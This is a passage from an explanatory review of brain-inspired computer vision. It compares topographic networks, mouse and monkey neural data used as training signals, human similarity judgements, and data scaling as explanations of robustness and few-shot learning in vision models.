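| CNN | 43.2% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Locally connected (α = 0) | 36.9% | 10% | 0.24 |
| Topographic, α = 1 | 34.5% | 9% | 0.29 |
| Topographic, α = 10 | 36.0% | 6% | 0.31 |
| Topographic, α = 100 | 35.8% | 4% | 0.33 |

Most of the differences from the CNN appear in the locally connected network even without a smoothness constraint. Removing weight sharing accounts for about six of the seven points of lost accuracy, as CNN theory predicts. It also accounts for most of the energy saving and more than half of the improvement in the match to people. Adding the smoothness constraint cuts the remaining energy use by up to 63% and further improves the match, with little additional loss of accuracy.

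The energy figures use the strength of the networks' signals to estimate how much energy they would use if they were made of biological neurons, not how much electricity a computer uses to run them. A topographic network has to store a separate filter for every unit, so it may well need more computing resources than a CNN on ordinary hardware.

A closer match to human behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean better generalisation. People recognise objects better in the places where they usually appear, and the topographic network partly reproduces this. An engineer would often prefer a network that recognises a cup equally well anywhere in the picture.

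Self-supervised learning with much heavier data augmentation recovered much of the lost accuracy, bringing the topographic network with α = 10 to 41.0%. The network also used less energy, but it no longer reproduced how people's position effects differ between kinds of object. Lu and colleagues did not report a CNN trained in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

### Topography with less loss of accuracy

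Engineers can also add topography to a network without giving up weight sharing. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) arranges a layer's filters on a sheet and trains the network so that the sheet resembles a blurred copy of itself. Blurring mixes each filter with its neighbours, so the resemblance is greatest when neighbouring filters are alike. The method works with CNNs and vision transformers.

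On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with this constraint lost 3% of its accuracy, compared with 6% for an earlier topographic design with the constraint in similar places. With the strongest constraint, the accuracy loss rose to 25%. A topographic ResNet-50 performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, a much smaller network.

In return, the networks used simpler codes. Deb and colleagues measured the effective dimensionality of each network's activity,

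D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal component. If four components have equal variance, D is 4. If their variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, D is about 1.9, because one component dominates. Smoother networks had a lower D, and accuracy did not explain the difference. Lower dimensionality makes a network easier to compress, but the experiments did not test whether it helps the network learn from fewer images.

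In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) arranged one layer of a small CNN as an 11 by 11 grid and encouraged neighbouring units to have either similar weights or similar activity. They trained ten networks for each setting on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Networks trained for similar weights were more robust to noise than both ordinary CNNs and networks trained for similar activity.

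This is the best evidence here that topography helps with altered images, but it covers only noise and very small networks. The constraint penalises the distance between neighbouring units' weights, which a network can also reduce by making all its weights smaller, so an ordinary penalty on large weights would be a useful control.

Wiring limits can also remove connections altogether. The University of Surrey's *Brain-inspired AI could cut energy use and boost performance* describes Topographical Sparse Mapping, which connects each unit only to nearby or related ones. According to PsyPost's *The secret to sustainable AI may have been in our brains*, an enhanced version removed up to 99% of the connections and sometimes performed better than the full network. Its 14% gain on CIFAR-100 was over the next best sparse method, and the university contrasts Topographical Sparse Mapping with fully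 connected networks, so neither comparison is with a standard CNN.

### A mouse's wiring in a small network

In *BioNIC*, Prasanth and Tivnan (2026) used real wiring instead of a general preference for short connections. They restricted some of their network's layers to the connections between neurons mapped in one column of a mouse's V1. They placed these layers after two convolutional layers, added inhibition, noise and other features, and trained the network to recognise seven emotions in small photographs of faces.

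The full model reached 59.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for an ordinary CNN. The researchers then removed one feature at a time, training each version three times.

| Feature removed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Data augmentation | −22.8 |
| Convolutional layers | −12.1 |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activity) | −9.1 |
| Label smoothing (training towards less certain answers) | −2.2 |
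| Mouse wiring | −1.0 |
| Connections within a layer | −0.6 |
| Inhibition based on the mouse data | −0.1 |
| Noise | 0.0 |

Prasanth and Tivnan describe data augmentation as a biological feature, because animals see objects under varied conditions. But it is also a standard engineering method, and it mattered about 23 times as much as the mouse wiring. If they had reported only the full model's score, a reader might have credited the wiring with accuracy that came mostly from ordinary training methods.

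Even the one-point benefit may not come from the mouse's wiring in particular. Removing the wiring constraint gives the network more connections and more opportunity to overfit, so any limit on connections might have helped. Comparing the mouse wiring with a random pattern that has the same number of connections would test this.

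## Training on brain recordings and human judgements

BioNIC copied part of a mouse's wiring, but wiring does not show what neurons respond to. Other researchers leave a network's architecture alone and train it to represent images the way a brain does, using recordings of neurons or people's judgements about which pictures are alike. They don't need to know which feature of the visual system makes it robust. If neurons' responses reflect that robustness, a network may be able to learn it from them.

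### Adding a second loss

The network learns two tasks at once, ordinary classification and matching the brain data. Its combined loss is

L = L_task + α · L_brain,

where α sets how much the brain data count.

L_brain can measure the network's errors in predicting each neuron's response. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, compared similarities instead. For each pair of images, they calculated how alike the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1, and did the same for the network's internal responses. The second loss for that pair was

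L_brain = [arctanh(S_net) − arctanh(S_brain)]².

The arctanh function stretches both ends of the similarity scale, so an error of a given size produces a larger loss there. If the network's similarity S_net is 0.2 and the neurons' similarity S_brain is 0.6, the loss is 0.24. If they are 0.55 and 0.95, the gap is still 0.4 but the loss is 1.47.

Li and colleagues consider matching similarities a stricter target than predicting neural responses. When a network predicts those responses through a final linear mapping, the mapping can compensate for large changes in the network's representation.

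### Scoring brain alignment

Researchers usually score brain alignment with just such a formula. Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks, starts with images that a monkey has seen while researchers recorded its neurons. The network processes the same images, and a regression finds the weights w and constant b that best predict a neuron's response from the activity a of one layer:

predicted response = w · a + b.

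Researchers fit the regression on some of the images and score it by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on the rest, so that a formula with thousands of weights can't succeed by memorising its examples. Because neurons are noisy, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, so researchers divide by the highest correlation the noise allows. If that maximum is 0.75, a correlation of 0.45 becomes a score of 0.6. They then take the median over neurons and usually report the score for the network's best layer.

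Fitting the weights can hide large differences between networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that very different architectures predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting, and even untrained CNNs can score well.

### A mouse as the teacher

Li and colleagues recorded from mice because genetic tools let them measure about 8,000 neurons at once. The mice saw 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, most of them only once. Single responses were too noisy to use directly, so they trained a small CNN to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions to calculate how similar the responses to different images were. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and match these similarities.

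With the strongest random noise, this network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without the second loss. It was slightly less accurate on clean images. Li and colleagues also measured the smallest adversarial change per pixel that made each network misclassify an image. The table gives the median, converted to brightness levels out of 255.

| Similarities used in training | Smallest successful change |
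|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| From another CNN (VGG-19) | 0.71 |
| From the mice, shuffled | 0.77 |
| From the mice | 0.87 |

Shuffling keeps the similarity values but assigns them to the wrong pairs of images, so the network learns nothing about which images evoked similar responses in the mouse brain. Training on the shuffled values still produced more than half of the improvement. The rest apparently depended on the mouse data, but it amounts to a tenth of a brightness level. Adversarial training reached about 7.4 levels.

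Raw recordings did not give the same boost as the predictions, so the "brain data" that worked had already passed through an artificial network. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, then stopped using mouse data. They found that the predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with similarities between the images' pixels, so they kept the loss and replaced S_brain with a simple rule. The target is almost 1 if the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8, almost −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise.

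Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained on mouse data to random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack. Both methods failed against another attack, SimBA. The mouse recordings therefore gave no advantage over a rule based on pixels in these tests. The rule teaches a network to treat nearly identical pictures as the same and most others as unrelated. It mainly protected against changes in fine detail, so it probably works much like the smoothing that may explain part of the V1 front ends' success. Using the pixel similarities without the threshold helped less.

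### Monkeys as teachers

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used 458 V1 neurons from two macaques that had viewed about 24,000 photographs. They trained VGG-19 to classify greyscale Tiny ImageNet pictures, and trained its early layers to predict the neurons' responses as well. The balance between the tasks was itself learned:

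L = L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n.

A larger σ_n gives the neural task less weight, and the log σ_n term stops σ_n from growing without limit. The same applies to σ_c and classification.

Across five training runs, training on the monkey data improved accuracy on 9 of 14 common corruptions. It helped with noise, blur and digital damage but not with weather effects. EVResNet50, with its artificial retina and V1, was also weak on weather, which suggests that early vision offers little protection against snow and fog.

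Safarani and colleagues used a cleaner control than the one in the mouse study. When they shuffled the responses so that these no longer matched the images, the benefit disappeared. The benefit therefore depended on the link between image and response, and not merely on the second loss adding noise to the training.

In another control, the researchers trained an "oracle" network directly on damaged images and adapted it to predict V1 responses. They then trained a fresh network to match the oracle's synthetic responses to clean images. The fresh network came close to the oracle's robustness on most corruptions, although it had never seen a damaged image. Responses to clean images can therefore transfer robustness from one system to another, and the teacher has to be robust but doesn't have to be a brain.

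In 2022 Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues turned to IT, at the end of the ventral stream. They recorded from IT in six macaques, trained networks to match the recordings, and tested the match on animals whose data they had not used. Networks that matched IT more closely made more human-like errors and resisted adversarial attacks better. However, the gains did not extend to object categories missing from the pictures the monkeys had seen. This seriously limits a method meant to improve generalisation, since nobody can record responses to every kind of object.

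*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) also reported better adversarial robustness, using another measure of similarity to neural data. But monkey neural data may not be the most robust training target available. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) measured how strongly small pixel changes could alter the responses of individual IT sites in monkeys, and suggested that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those sites.

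These experiments mostly tested robustness. Li and colleagues mentioned early signs that neural data also helped networks learn from few examples, but gave no figures.

### Learning from the odd one out

The best recent evidence on learning from few examples comes from human judgements, which are much easier to collect than recordings. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper led by Google DeepMind, starts from the observation that networks are fairly good at placing similar things together, such as two breeds of dog, but poor at capturing broader relations between categories. One ViT represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

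The method, AligNet, has three stages. The first uses THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers took SigLIP, a large network trained on captioned web images, and learned a linear adjustment to its output that raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. This is close to the ceiling of 66.7% set by disagreement between people.

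In the second stage, this adjusted network acted as a teacher and judged ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs. It gave each pair a probability of being the best match:

p_ij = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)],

where S_ij is the similarity of images i and j. If the three similarities are 2, 0 and 0, the first pair gets 79% and the others about 11% each. The teacher therefore passes on its uncertainty as well as its choice.

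Finally, other pretrained networks learned to reproduce these probabilities. Their loss was

L = Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the last term keeps the student's weights θ near their starting values θ₀ so that it does not forget what it already knew.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested each network with a linear probe and only one labelled image per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The accuracy of the network DINOv2 rose 2.7-fold on a test with cat and dog breeds.

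The networks also handled distribution shift better. The BREEDS tests train a classifier on some members of a category, such as Dalmatians and schnauzers, and test it on others, such as poodles. All the networks improved on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, they improved by up to 9.5 percentage points.

### How much the human judgements contributed

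The student networks learned from human judgements and from SigLIP at the same time. SigLIP was trained on far more images than some of the students, which were trained only on ImageNet. A fair control therefore has to use the same teacher without the human adjustment. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), a preprint, describes this control, called UnaligNet.

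With one labelled image per class, UnaligNet produced most of the improvement by copying a stronger network, a common engineering technique called distillation. The human adjustment added a small further gain, which was statistically significant across networks and datasets.

The human judgements may matter more for the BREEDS results. Even SigLIP improved when it was trained on its own adjusted judgements, and some students scored higher than SigLIP on one of the tests. BREEDS also suits the method because networks do better on it when they group animals with animals and furniture with furniture, which is what they learn from the judgements.

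Gains on ordinary image damage were smaller. On average, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C and 1.4 on ImageNet-R, but the SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. With SigLIP2, a stronger successor, the effect on the out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet was negligible or harmful, though results still improved on most tests with few labels. These results fit the idea that better pretraining already provides part of what models learn from the judgements.

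The judgements also helped little without the teacher. Training students directly on THINGS usually made them worse than before at learning ImageNet classes from one example. They overfitted, probably because THINGS covers only 1,854 images.

### Why low alignment can also go with fast learning

Some networks that represent images very differently from people still learn well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) offer an information-theoretic explanation in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*.

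Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" Each answer is one bit. The student interprets the answers in its own representation, where a fraction ε of them are wrong. The useful information in each answer is then

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If ε is 0.1, the student needs 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. If ε is 0.4, it needs 34 times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. But at 0.9 the factor is 1.9 again, because a student that is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. Plotted against alignment, learning performance should therefore be U-shaped.

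Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. On CIFAR-100, networks with unusually high or low alignment with these judgements learned better from few examples than networks with near-average alignment. The pattern for robustness was similar. The table gives mean accuracy for groups of five networks.

| Test | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
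|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are very large, but five networks could easily come from just one or two families. Across all 491 networks, after controlling for ImageNet accuracy, these scores correlated with distance from average alignment at only 0.17 to 0.24.

The left side of the U also fits the theory less well than it seems. In the theory, performance is worst when exactly half of the answers are wrong, and it improves to the left of that point only because the student's representation is systematically reversed. The experiment measured distance from the average network, which may not lie at that point. The BEiT family of transformers had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. These networks may have found useful features that people do not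 share, which would not require a reversed representation.

On both explanations, highly aligned networks often learn well from few examples, but a network can also do so without high alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that raising a network's alignment from low to moderate might do harm.

### Do better networks match the brain better?

In an early Brain-Score analysis, networks' ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.92 with how well they predicted IT responses, although the link was weaker among the best networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that the relationship had since reversed. On three sets of IT recordings from the Brain-Score website, newer and more accurate networks tended to predict neurons' responses worse.

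They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys and found the same trade-off. Transformers, self-supervised learning, extra training data and adversarial training did not remove it. The recordings also showed which part of a picture drove each neuron. IT neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues near faces, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. The dataset was small, with 14 photographs per monkey and 95 neurons from regions chosen for their response to faces, but the Brain-Score data suggested the same trade-off.

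Human judgements also helped networks predict IT. Players of an online game had marked the parts of about 200,000 images that were important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues added a loss that penalised a network for relying on other parts. Six networks trained this way predicted IT better than any of the others, and the method does not require giving up accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and matching the brain therefore seems to come from how engineers currently train networks.

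In 2025 Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre reported a similar pattern on three benchmarks of primate vision. As networks approached or passed human accuracy, their alignment levelled off and in some cases fell. Gokce and Schrimpf's results from 600 models they trained themselves support the levelling off but not the fall. With larger models and datasets, object recognition became steadily more like that of primates, but the match to neural recordings stopped improving.

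Alignment is also a poor guide to robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared a wide range of models and found only a weak correlation between average alignment and resistance to attacks. Benchmarks of texture and shape predicted robustness best. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary networks.

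### Why correlations cannot settle the cause

Even a strong correlation would not show that resembling the brain makes a network generalise better, because robustness might instead make networks resemble the brain. Adversarial training had this effect in the work that led to the VOneBlock. In *Brain-Like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, Toosi and Issa (2023) examined ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained to resist random noise or adversarial changes, without any brain data. Both kinds predicted monkey V1 better than ordinary networks. The noise-trained versions classified only 11% to 39% of clean images correctly, compared with 75% for a standard ResNet-50, so a network can match V1 well and still recognise images very poorly.

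As with shape bias and robustness, some other factor might improve both alignment and learning from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet tended to improve both. Comparing networks with equal ImageNet accuracy does not remove this influence, because they may have been trained on very different amounts of data. Networks from the same family also tend to have similar scores, so the 491 networks provide much less evidence than 491 independent ones would.

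Safarani and colleagues' shuffled control is stronger evidence than a correlation across hundreds of downloaded models because it changes the brain data and keeps everything else fixed. It shows that real responses helped, but not which property of those responses was responsible. Attias and colleagues' pixel rule shows how simple that property might be.

The alignment score may mostly measure what trained networks have in common. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different architectures, tasks and training data to find dimensions of activity that recurred across them. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were the ones that nearly all the networks shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain. A high score may therefore do little to explain why one network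 generalises better than another.

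## More data and better training as the rival explanation

If networks with very different designs learn much the same representations, their training may matter more than any feature copied from the brain. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known general argument for this view.

### The bitter lesson as an argument

Sutton draws on 70 years of AI research. The argument has three premises:

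1. Building human knowledge into a system improves it in the short term.
2. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and general methods such as search and learning gain more from it than hand-built knowledge does.
3. Systems with built-in knowledge eventually stop improving, and the knowledge may even get in the way.

General methods overtake hand-built ones. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and Go programs succeeded about 20 years later with search and learning. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image regions. Sutton points out that modern networks use only convolution and certain invariances instead.

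That exception matters because convolution was inspired by the visual cortex and builds in an assumption about space. Sutton advises against building in ideas about space or symmetry, but his essay's own example of success relies on such an idea. Another feature of the visual system might stay useful for as long as convolution has.

The first premise overstates the benefits of biological constraints, which help early only if they suit the task. Feedback connections helped γ-Net when it had only 10 or 20 training photographs. But EVResNet50's front end lowered accuracy on clean images, and a contrast-based front end made the best street-scene network worse.

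The third premise is too strong. CNNs matched ViTs even on very large datasets, so a constraint can stop helping without hurting performance. A fixed reduction in the data needed, like Model C's in the learning-curve example, would persist even as datasets grow.

The second premise is about computing power, but most of the evidence in vision is about the number of training images. The two usually grow together, but cheaper computing does not increase the number of scans available for a rare disease.

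### Larger datasets and robustness

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested how much larger datasets help. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes, noise and low contrast, and gave the same pictures to 52 networks.

The size of the training set had the largest effect on robustness. CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images were far more robust than standard CNNs trained on ImageNet, and one of them, Noisy Student, beat people by a wide margin. Architecture also contributed, since ViTs trained only on ImageNet did better than standard CNNs. Self-supervised learning made little difference when the data augmentation was the same. Adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to ordinary image distortions.

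People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then saw a pattern that interrupted further processing. This made the comparison with one-pass networks fairer, but people might have done better with more time.

Dataset size was not the whole explanation either. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, made more human-like errors than Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images. To find out why, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabelled by CLIP, but the new labels did not make it more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method also did badly. CLIP's success seems to have depended on combining that method with a suitable architecture.

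In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues built a ViT more than five times larger than any previous one of its kind. Nothing in its architecture was designed to favour shape, but its shape bias reached 87%, a record at the time, compared with about 96% for people. Its robustness also improved. But *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no clear relationship between shape bias and the size of the language component in vision-language models.

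### New kinds of damage

Training sets of billions of web images already include blur, noise and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a network trained on them generalises out of distribution. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph from small unrelated pictures of similar colour, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers.

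One study compared 58 vision models with 19 people on six kinds of image distortion, giving the people 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The best models roughly matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. People still beat every model on the most severe vertical-line pictures. The comparison uses the best model for each distortion, so it does not show that any single model is equally robust to all six.

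Web-scale training therefore also improves tolerance of unfamiliar damage, but training on the same kind of damage still helps a lot. One large ViT averaged 57% across the six distortions, compared with 99.8% on undamaged photographs. After further training on images with the same distortions, it averaged 88%. This supports the view that training data can make models robust, but engineers cannot collect examples of every kind of damage in advance.

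### Do accurate models make human mistakes?

Two viewers can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how often they are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both are 80% accurate, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If c_obs is 0.84, κ is then 0.5.

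In the 2021 study, more accurate networks had higher error consistency with people on five kinds of picture, including sketches and silhouettes. On the other 12, the errors of more robust networks were no more human-like than those of less robust ones. On LAION-C, error consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models, so higher accuracy had not made errors more human-like.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including several leading systems from the first half of 2026. The models had to identify 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also seen. The table shows a selection.

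| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ViT trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |

Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of them (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5) reached the average consistency between two people. Newer models were not always more human-like, as the two versions of Claude Opus show.

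With only 80 pictures, many of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's accuracy, for example, has a margin of error from 66% to 85%. Consistency between pairs of people also ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Silhouettes are one of the five kinds of picture on which accurate networks already made more human-like errors in 2021, so the result may not extend to noisy or low-contrast pictures.

The same models agreed with people much less about which of three objects was the odd one out. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched people's most common choice in 56% of cases, while always choosing the same position would have matched it in 39%. When the test was repeated, people's most common choice stayed the same in 86% of cases.

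Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used older models but a wider range of image damage. They grouped the pictures by how difficult people found them, which revealed a reversal that a single average would have hidden. CNNs made more human-like errors than ViTs when the damage was mild, but less human-like ones when it was severe. CLIP and similar models did best overall, though none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

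Progress has been uneven across tasks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that multimodal language models, which process both images and text, now describe scenes much as people do. On the harder of its two image sets, earlier models' descriptions had been worse than the lowest-ranked human ones. The main remaining difference was that the models relied on different parts of the image than people did.

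Models were much weaker at spatial judgement. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people found the inconsistency in 79% to 87% of cases, depending on how many labelled options there were. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, scored between 22% and 38%. Later models may do better, but high accuracy at naming objects did not give these two human-level spatial judgement.

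### Training data compared with architecture

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, tested how well 224 models predicted human brain activity. They compared models that differed in one factor but were otherwise matched. CNNs and transformers did about equally well, as did models trained with and without captions. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

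The study measured brain alignment, which is a poor guide to how well a network generalises. Conwell and colleagues also warn that the formulas that link models to brain data may be too flexible. *Representation Biases* describes how networks can represent some features much more strongly than others, which may also distort comparisons with the brain.

Later work supports the view that training matters, though data is not the only factor. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, and all three affected how similar the models were to the brain. The largest models trained on images most typical of human experience were the most similar. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, confirmed across eight sets of brain recordings that the gaps between architectures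 narrow as training increases.

A network's errors also depend heavily on its training data. Geirhos and colleagues compared two copies of one architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet. The copies' errors were less alike than those of two different CNNs both trained on ImageNet. The researchers attribute this to networks learning the same shortcuts from the same data, such as recognising an object from its usual background.

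*Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* shows that models trained on images of objects in realistic scenes, with varied lighting, viewpoints and materials, generalised to natural images far better than specialised architectures.

But this "visual diet" itself imitates biology, as does the child's video from which Orhan and Lake's generic networks learned useful features. Evidence that data matter more than architecture therefore counts against copying the brain's structure, but not against copying the conditions in which animals learn.

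### Does benchmark success show human-like vision?

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that predicting people's answers or brain activity does not show that a network sees as people do. The network may be using features that merely accompany the ones people use. For example, if most aeroplanes in a test appear against the sky, a network that detects sky will often agree with a person who recognises the plane. To find out which features a network uses, researchers have to vary them separately, as psychologists do. In such tests networks often behave unlike people. For instance, they rely more on local details than on overall shape, and they do not group parts of a picture as people do.

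*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* had reached a similar conclusion, on the grounds that a system can recognise objects in many different ways.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, replied that Bowers and colleagues were right that some claims about the networks were exaggerated, but were too pessimistic about the networks themselves. They called any difference between networks and people a "snapshot in time", and noted that networks had already overcome much of their sensitivity to damaged images. They also doubted that we should expect networks trained only to label photographs to reproduce the results of psychological experiments. They added that no traditional model of vision does better, because such models explain isolated effects and cannot name the object in a photograph.

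Another reply, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), proposes improving learning algorithms as well as training data.

Bowers and colleagues have the better argument about what benchmarks show, and the trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well it predicts IT neurons strengthens it. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that this trade-off begins at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. EVA-02 was more accurate than people on a corrected version of ImageNet but matched IT no better than a network from 2019. ViTs often relied on incidental features such as watermarks.

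Wichmann and colleagues are right, however, that a current failure does not prove a permanent limit. Four models have since reached human-level error consistency on silhouettes, at least in one small test. Researchers can measure progress on the rest of Bowers and colleagues' list, and *MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox for testing networks on key psychological experiments.

Engineers may not need a network to process images as people do. A network that finds tumours using patterns doctors overlook could be very useful. But if it relies on an incidental feature of its training data, such as one hospital's watermark, its accuracy may fall sharply on scans from elsewhere.

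### Replies to the bitter lesson

The best reply to Sutton is that some fields will never have much data. Linsley and colleagues think feedback and similar constraints are especially useful in those fields, and γ-Net's results on cell membranes are consistent with this. But those networks were trained from random weights. An engineer with few labelled scans can instead adapt a large network trained on other images, and most of AligNet's gain with few labels came from copying a stronger network. A brain-like constraint has to work better than adapting a large network, and it is most likely to do so when the new images look very different from that network's training images.

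Another reply is that training at scale is expensive. Geirhos and colleagues had mixed feelings about their results, partly because many academic laboratories cannot afford training on that scale. A constraint that saved computation would be valuable even if scale could eventually match its accuracy. On current hardware, however, biological features often take more computing time. γ-Net trained much more slowly than its feedforward rival because graphics processors get their speed from doing many calculations in parallel, while a recurrent network must finish each step before starting the next.

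Further scaling may also leave some gaps. When networks were already trained with PRIME augmentation, the V1 front end's remaining advantage was mostly against adversarial attacks, which the tests of very large models described above did not include. Spatial judgement may be another gap. But even where scaling leaves a gap, experiments still have to show that a brain-like model can close it.

Linsley and colleagues propose a compromise that accepts much of Sutton's argument. They would train large networks on changing, interactive scenes that resemble an animal's experience, and let the networks discover their own strategies. They suggest a flexible network might learn the equivalent of feedback this way, but they find it hard to imagine topography or neural noise appearing unless engineers build them in.

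### Brain-inspired parts of leading systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can only partly tell which brain-inspired components they contain. Open models are easier to inspect. LLaVA, for example, processes images with CLIP's ViT, which first applies the same learned filters to every patch. This step is mathematically a convolution with no overlap between positions, so LLaVA still uses local shared filters in a reduced form. Attention is named after a concept in psychology but does not model a known brain circuit. LLaVA has no artificial retina or fixed V1 filters.

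Some leading systems also imitate one function of eye movements. GPT-5, for example, can enlarge part of an image while it works on a question. *AdaptMMBench* (2026) attributed 42.3% of GPT-5's errors to failures in this kind of visual reasoning, such as zooming in on the wrong region or applying the wrong transformation. Glimpse models have the same weakness because they also depend on looking in the right place. But zooming is an optional software tool, whereas a fovea always limits what an animal can see.

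These systems show that a network can become very accurate without closely copying the visual system. But engineers choose designs partly for their speed on graphics processors, so the absence of brain-like components does not show that they would fail at the same scale. Testing that would require training two very large models that differ only in the biological component, which few laboratories could afford.
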